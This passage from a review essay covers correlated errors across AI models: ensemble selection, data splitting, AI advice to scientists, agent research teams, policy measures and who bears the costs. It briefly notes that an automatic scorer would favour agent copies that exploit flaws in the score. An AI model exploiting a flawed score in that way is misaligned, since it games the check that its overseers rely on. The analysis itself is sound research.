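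The correction can separate pairs that have similar raw distances. A Granite model and a Hermes model had a raw distance of 0.675, and GPT-5.6 and a Grok model had 0.678. After the correction, the first pair scored −0.047 and the second scored +0.013. A negative score means that the models were more alike than the length and characters of their responses would predict.

After accounting for accuracy and similarity in meaning, the mean partial correlation between these scores and shared wrong answers was −0.216 (95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122). The relationship is weak, explaining about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but on six of them, taken separately, it could have been due to chance. It was also weaker with common compression programs such as gzip.

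Even so, the scores were useful for choosing which models should vote together. Tieman and Markou ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five models by how distinct their members were, and compared the top 200 with other groups of the same accuracy. A group gave an answer if at least three members agreed on it. Per 100 questions, the selected groups gave fewer wrong answers than the others (11.4 compared with 12.7) and slightly more correct ones (72.4 compared with 71.6). When the rule required four matching answers, the selected groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered.

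These results compare groups of five with each other, so they do not show that a vote beats the best single model. The researchers used benchmark results to make sure the groups were equally accurate. An operator without an answer key can't do this, and might choose a model that is unusual because it is bad. A different prompt or randomness setting can also change a model's score without changing what the model knows. The method is therefore best for narrowing a long list to a few candidates, which the operator can then test on questions with known answers.

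Tieman and Markou think the effect is modest partly because the models they could choose from had little diversity. The models came from 20 providers, but their responses varied little in meaning. Better selection cannot fix that, so someone has to train models that differ more.

### Training models to fail separately

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked whether several models trained on one dataset can fail together as rarely as models trained on separate datasets, and the answer depends on why a model fails.

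Models trained on the same data may all make the same error if the data lack the evidence needed to avoid it. Suppose one in 1,000 loan applicants is a reliable borrower with unusual financial records. A random sample of 1,000 past loans has a 37% chance of including no such borrowers. Five models trained on a sample without them may all reject these applicants, and training more models on the same sample will not help. With 5,000 loans, the chance of including none falls to 0.7%.

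That figure is the same whether the five models share all 5,000 loans or each train on a separate 1,000. With separate data, though, each model has a 37% chance of learning nothing about the group. Here the protection comes from having more independent data, and dividing the data among the models adds none. Cohen and colleagues prove that this need for more data is unavoidable in the worst case. Reducing the chance of a joint failure from 1% to 0.01% takes about twice as much data. They warn that running several models without independent data gives "false security".

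In other cases, a model fails because of random choices in training, such as its starting weights. If the data are adequate and 10% of training runs get a certain applicant wrong, five separate runs on the same data will all get that applicant wrong only 0.001% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for learning methods whose prediction about a given case rarely changes when the sample changes but the random choices stay the same. If a single run errs on a case 5% of the time and a new sample changes the prediction 1% of the time, then for at least 90% of samples, the probability that five runs all err is at most 0.03%. Methods this stable need so much data that giving each model its own sample usually takes less.

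A developer with a fixed amount of data can also split it between two models. According to the paper's worst-case bounds, two models trained on separate halves fail together less often than one model trained on all the data fails. The gain is only a logarithmic factor, and each model is weaker, as Hodel and West's language models also were when the training text was divided among them.

The proofs cover yes/no classification, and the result on splitting also assumes that the labels are correct and that the learner can represent a rule that makes no errors. Cohen and colleagues leave models that share pretrained parts for future work. Still, the distinction suggests an inexpensive test, which is to retrain with new random choices and check whether a mistake recurs. If some runs fix the mistake, developers can get diversity from the data they have. If it appears in every run, as the car-wash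 mistake might, fixing it probably requires different data or methods.

### Advice for a whole community

An operator who chooses C improves its own reviews but does not help the many people who keep using A. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated a community of 100 scientists who all take advice from one AI system.

The simulation uses the same type of landscape as Lazer and Friedman's. A research strategy consists of 20 yes/no decisions, and in the main results the value of each decision depends on nine others. The AI can advise on ten of the decisions, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to work with patients. Scientists can also test changes themselves, but only to the 5, 10 or 15 decisions in their speciality.

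In each round, a scientist has a 10% chance of looking at colleagues and copying the most successful one's strategy if it is better than their own. Otherwise the scientist either asks the AI for advice or tries changing one decision, and keeps any change that helps. Asking the AI takes up the whole round, even if the advice is useless. Fazelpour and colleagues compared three kinds of advice.

| Advice | What the AI recommends | Effect compared with having no AI |
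|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The most successful scientist's choices on all ten decisions | Helps if the two sets of decisions are largely separate and scientists ask only moderately often. Otherwise does little or harms |
| Randomised | The choices of a random scientist from the top tenth | Helps with the same kind of problem, even with heavy use if the two sets are fully separate. Otherwise does little or harms |
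| Fitted | The one change that would most improve this scientist's strategy | Helps across a much wider range of problems and rates of use |

Uniform advice fails when the two sets of decisions depend heavily on each other. An analysis method that works for a team with thousands of patients may be wrong for a team with 30. The smaller team will then reject the advice and lose a round. Randomising the advice doesn't solve this, because it only changes whose unsuitable method the team receives.

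When scientists do accept uniform advice, they may settle on the same strategy too early. Such advice reduced diversity by 25% on average. This did no harm where the advice led everyone to a good strategy, but it harmed the most capable communities the most. Scientists with 15 decisions in their speciality gained at first but often ended up worse off than with no AI, while those with five decisions kept a small benefit.

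Fitted advice also recommends smaller changes than uniform advice, so Fazelpour et al. tested a version that copied all ten decisions from the colleague whose decisions would best suit the user. This version also did much better than uniform advice, which suggests that the fit matters apart from the size of the changes.

The favourable result for fitted advice depends on strong assumptions. The simulation gives the AI each scientist's whole strategy and the exact benefit of every possible change. Scientists immediately see whether advice has worked, so bad advice only wastes their time. An AI that sometimes recommended a random change did only slightly worse. But real models make systematic errors, which the simulation leaves out. If one model is wrong about a statistical method, thousands of scientists may get advice that fits their circumstances but contains the same mistake. Fitting advice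 to each user keeps methods varied, but it does not make the errors in the advice independent.

### Populations of AI research agents

Copies of one model may settle on the same approach even without advice. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 turn a small Qwen base model into an assistant. Within an hour, all four were building on the same public collection of reasoning examples. The agents later tried a few alternatives but dropped them because the scores were lower.

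After 104 hours, the agents' model still scored 48.2 on a set of hidden tests, compared with 47.9 for Alibaba's own version, so agreeing early may have done little harm. It is more worrying that the agents rarely checked whether the answers in their training data were correct. If the data contains its teacher's mistakes, using four agents gives little protection against them, because all four tend to skip that check.

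Starting agents with different ideas diversifies their methods only briefly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes teams of five agents that looked for ways to stop a small model from obeying harmful requests. Some teams received five different human ideas and others received one. The researchers sorted the proposed methods into eight families and measured how evenly each team used them. Teams with five ideas began with the equivalent of 3.7 equally used families, compared with 2.8 for teams with one. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run every team was down to about 1.3. Neither kind of guidance improved the results.

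Repeated interventions seem to work better. Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that a research agent tends to keep refining the type of solution it chose early on. They pause the agent at intervals, start four copies from its current files without its chat history, and continue with the most successful copy. On 13 research and engineering tasks, this method averaged a normalised score of 0.78, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs on the same computing budget. In tests on 11 of the tasks, clearing the history and running several copies each helped, but doing both helped most.

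The copies' errors stay alike because every copy has the same weights. The method also needs an automatic score to pick the best copy, and it will favor copies that benefit from any flaw in that score.

*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) uses institutions to try to maintain diversity. Its system has about ten thousand AI researchers, led by a few hundred agents that compete for grants of computing time. Some lead agents prefer untried approaches, some extend existing results, and others try to refute them. Labs present their work at periodic conferences, which gives competing approaches time to develop before everyone sees which is ahead.

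The early results are mixed. The first call for proposals asked only for better pretraining, yet the labs converged on one technique, which builds a large model from a smaller trained one. But the institutions did encourage checking. One lab rebuilt the training process from scratch and reported using about 30% less computing, though labs that separately tested the underlying claim disagreed. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared the system with unorganised agents using the same amount of computing, so nobody knows whether the institutions improved the research.

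### Comparing structural measures

The measures below could change which models exist, what those models learn or what buyers know about them.

| Measure | What it changes | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training data | Gaps and misconceptions that come from shared text | Collecting new data, or training each model on less | Proofs for simple classifiers and experiments with small language models |
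| Separate base models | Errors inherited through copied weights | A full training run, often for a weaker model | Errors are only slightly less correlated across companies than within them |
| Rival tests | Which versions developers keep | Writing and auditing more tests, and less comparable scores | Worked examples and one simulation of benchmark use |
| Disclosure of ancestry | Whether buyers can avoid close relatives | Low, but developers may have to reveal trade secrets | Related models get similar questions right. No test of whether disclosure changes what buyers choose |
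| Public funding of neglected approaches | Which approaches survive long enough for testing | Money for work that will often fail | Simulations of scientists, none of AI developers |
| Monitoring of joint failure | Whether anyone notices shared errors | Labelled questions and repeated testing | Direct measurement, though very accurate models need large tests |

Monitoring should come first, because without it nobody can tell whether the other measures are working. Disclosure also takes little effort, and people can check many of the declarations about open-weight models by comparing weights. Neither monitoring nor disclosure makes errors more diverse unless buyers or funders act on the information.

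Training separate base models is the most expensive way to diversify errors, and the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. A new base model trained on the same web text with the same methods may add little diversity for its cost. Public money would probably add more diversity if it funded models trained on different data or with different methods. Rival tests could also give developers a reason to keep such models different, as long as the tests do not share an answer key or a judge.

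Funding bodies are well placed to support neglected approaches because they can see a whole field and don't have to choose a single winner. They could spend most of their money on promising work and reserve a small part for alternatives. When experts disagree about which alternatives are promising, a lottery among sound proposals would keep funders from choosing only the ones that look familiar. Grants also need to last several years, because a team with its own data and training software can't easily switch approaches. Researchers who take on unpopular projects risk their careers for everyone's benefit, so they may need extra pay or job security.

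Limiting communication between developers fits real institutions less well, because researchers want to publish and slowing the spread of good results wastes time when the problem turns out to be easy. Short periods of separation are more practical. In the Event Horizon Telescope project, four teams produced images of a black hole separately before comparing them. AI developers could analyse a safety test the same way, much as agents can answer alone before they see one another's work.

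Companies make diversity harder to manage because they learn from published research but keep much of their own research private. Governments could require them to release results after a delay, which would preserve some of the reward for being first. The most useful results to release would be failed approaches and their models' answers to individual test questions, because outsiders could use those answers to count the questions that several models get wrong.

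An organization can also preserve diversity for too long. For example, a hospital should not diagnose some patients with a worse model just to keep that model in use. It can instead use the better model for every diagnosis and run the other as a reviewer, which also shows where the two disagree.

### Who would pay

The operator in the first example has a reason to pay for C because it benefits from C's different errors. A buyer who wants only one model has no such reason, since C gives five more wrong answers per 100 questions than A, and it doesn't help the buyer that C's errors differ from those of other people's models. If most customers want a single model, C's developer will have to rely on the smaller market for second opinions.

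Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, works out when such individual choices are bad for the group. Each farm uses one model to decide how much fertilizer to apply. A model's errors are partly specific to each farm and partly common to everyone who uses it. Across many farms the specific errors roughly cancel out, but the common ones add up and may, for example, pollute a whole region. With two models whose common errors are unrelated, moving some farms to the less accurate one lowers the total cost if

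λ > (r₂ − r₁) / (2 × s × r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the average squared errors of the better and the worse model, and s is the share of that error common to all users. λ is the weight on the squared average error across all farms, relative to the squared errors on individual farms. If r₁ is 10, r₂ is 12 and s is 25%, the threshold for λ is 0.4. Above it, the region benefits when some farms switch to the worse model, but those farms get worse advice.

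If the two models' common errors are related, the formula subtracts their covariance from s × r₁, which is 2.5 in the example. A covariance of 2 raises the threshold from 0.4 to 2, and if the covariance is 2.5 or more, no value of λ justifies switching. Paying people to use different models therefore wastes money if the models make the same errors.

Belgaid applied this to cereal farming in Morocco, allowing the average error on individual farms to rise by no more than 10%. Spreading farms over three models reduced the modelled cost by 11–42%, depending on the crop. The reduction was 1–16% when the models' common errors had a correlation of 0.5, and it almost disappeared at 0.95. Belgaid assumed the values of λ, s and the correlations, so these figures illustrate the formula but are weak evidence about real farms.

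Self-interest does less harm in some settings. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied firms that hire in random order and choose their own source of advice about candidates. They proved that the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice as much as the one that self-interested firms reach. If earlier firms have already hired at least half, by value, of the candidates who would be hired in the best arrangement, the actual result is at least half as good as the best. Otherwise, more than half of that value was still available to firms that switched to the advice they would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much.

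A loss of up to half is still large, and the proof assumes that the sources of advice are independent and more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Firms also compete for the same candidates, so they benefit from noticing someone whom others have missed. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives an example in which two firms' AI screeners can read either CVs or cover letters. Both sources are equally informative, but the firms hire worse workers if both screeners read the same one. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot a medical question and gets a wrong answer doesn't benefit if other people get different wrong answers.

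Models may not behave differently from one another even when they are rewarded for it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models kept making similar choices although the rewards favoured different ones, while people varied theirs. An operator who wants varied behaviour may have to choose different models instead of relying on rewards.

Companies that combine several models could make diversity profitable. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates. Hiring was best when all firms used the average of many independent assessments, slightly worse when each firm used its own assessment, and worst when all firms relied on the same one. A company that sells combined answers could therefore charge for the improvement and pass some of the money to C's developer. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical, because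 someone has to pay for the separate assessments. Customers who all used the same combination would also share its remaining errors.

The remaining cost falls most naturally on organisations that suffer when many users fail at once. A health service that buys AI for hundreds of hospitals has a reason to pay for a second base model that no single hospital would buy, because it bears the cost when they all make the same mistake. The same is true of an insurer that covers many companies using the same model. Either could require its members to measure joint failures and offer better terms to those whose reviewers catch more errors. Members should not get better terms simply for using a different vendor.
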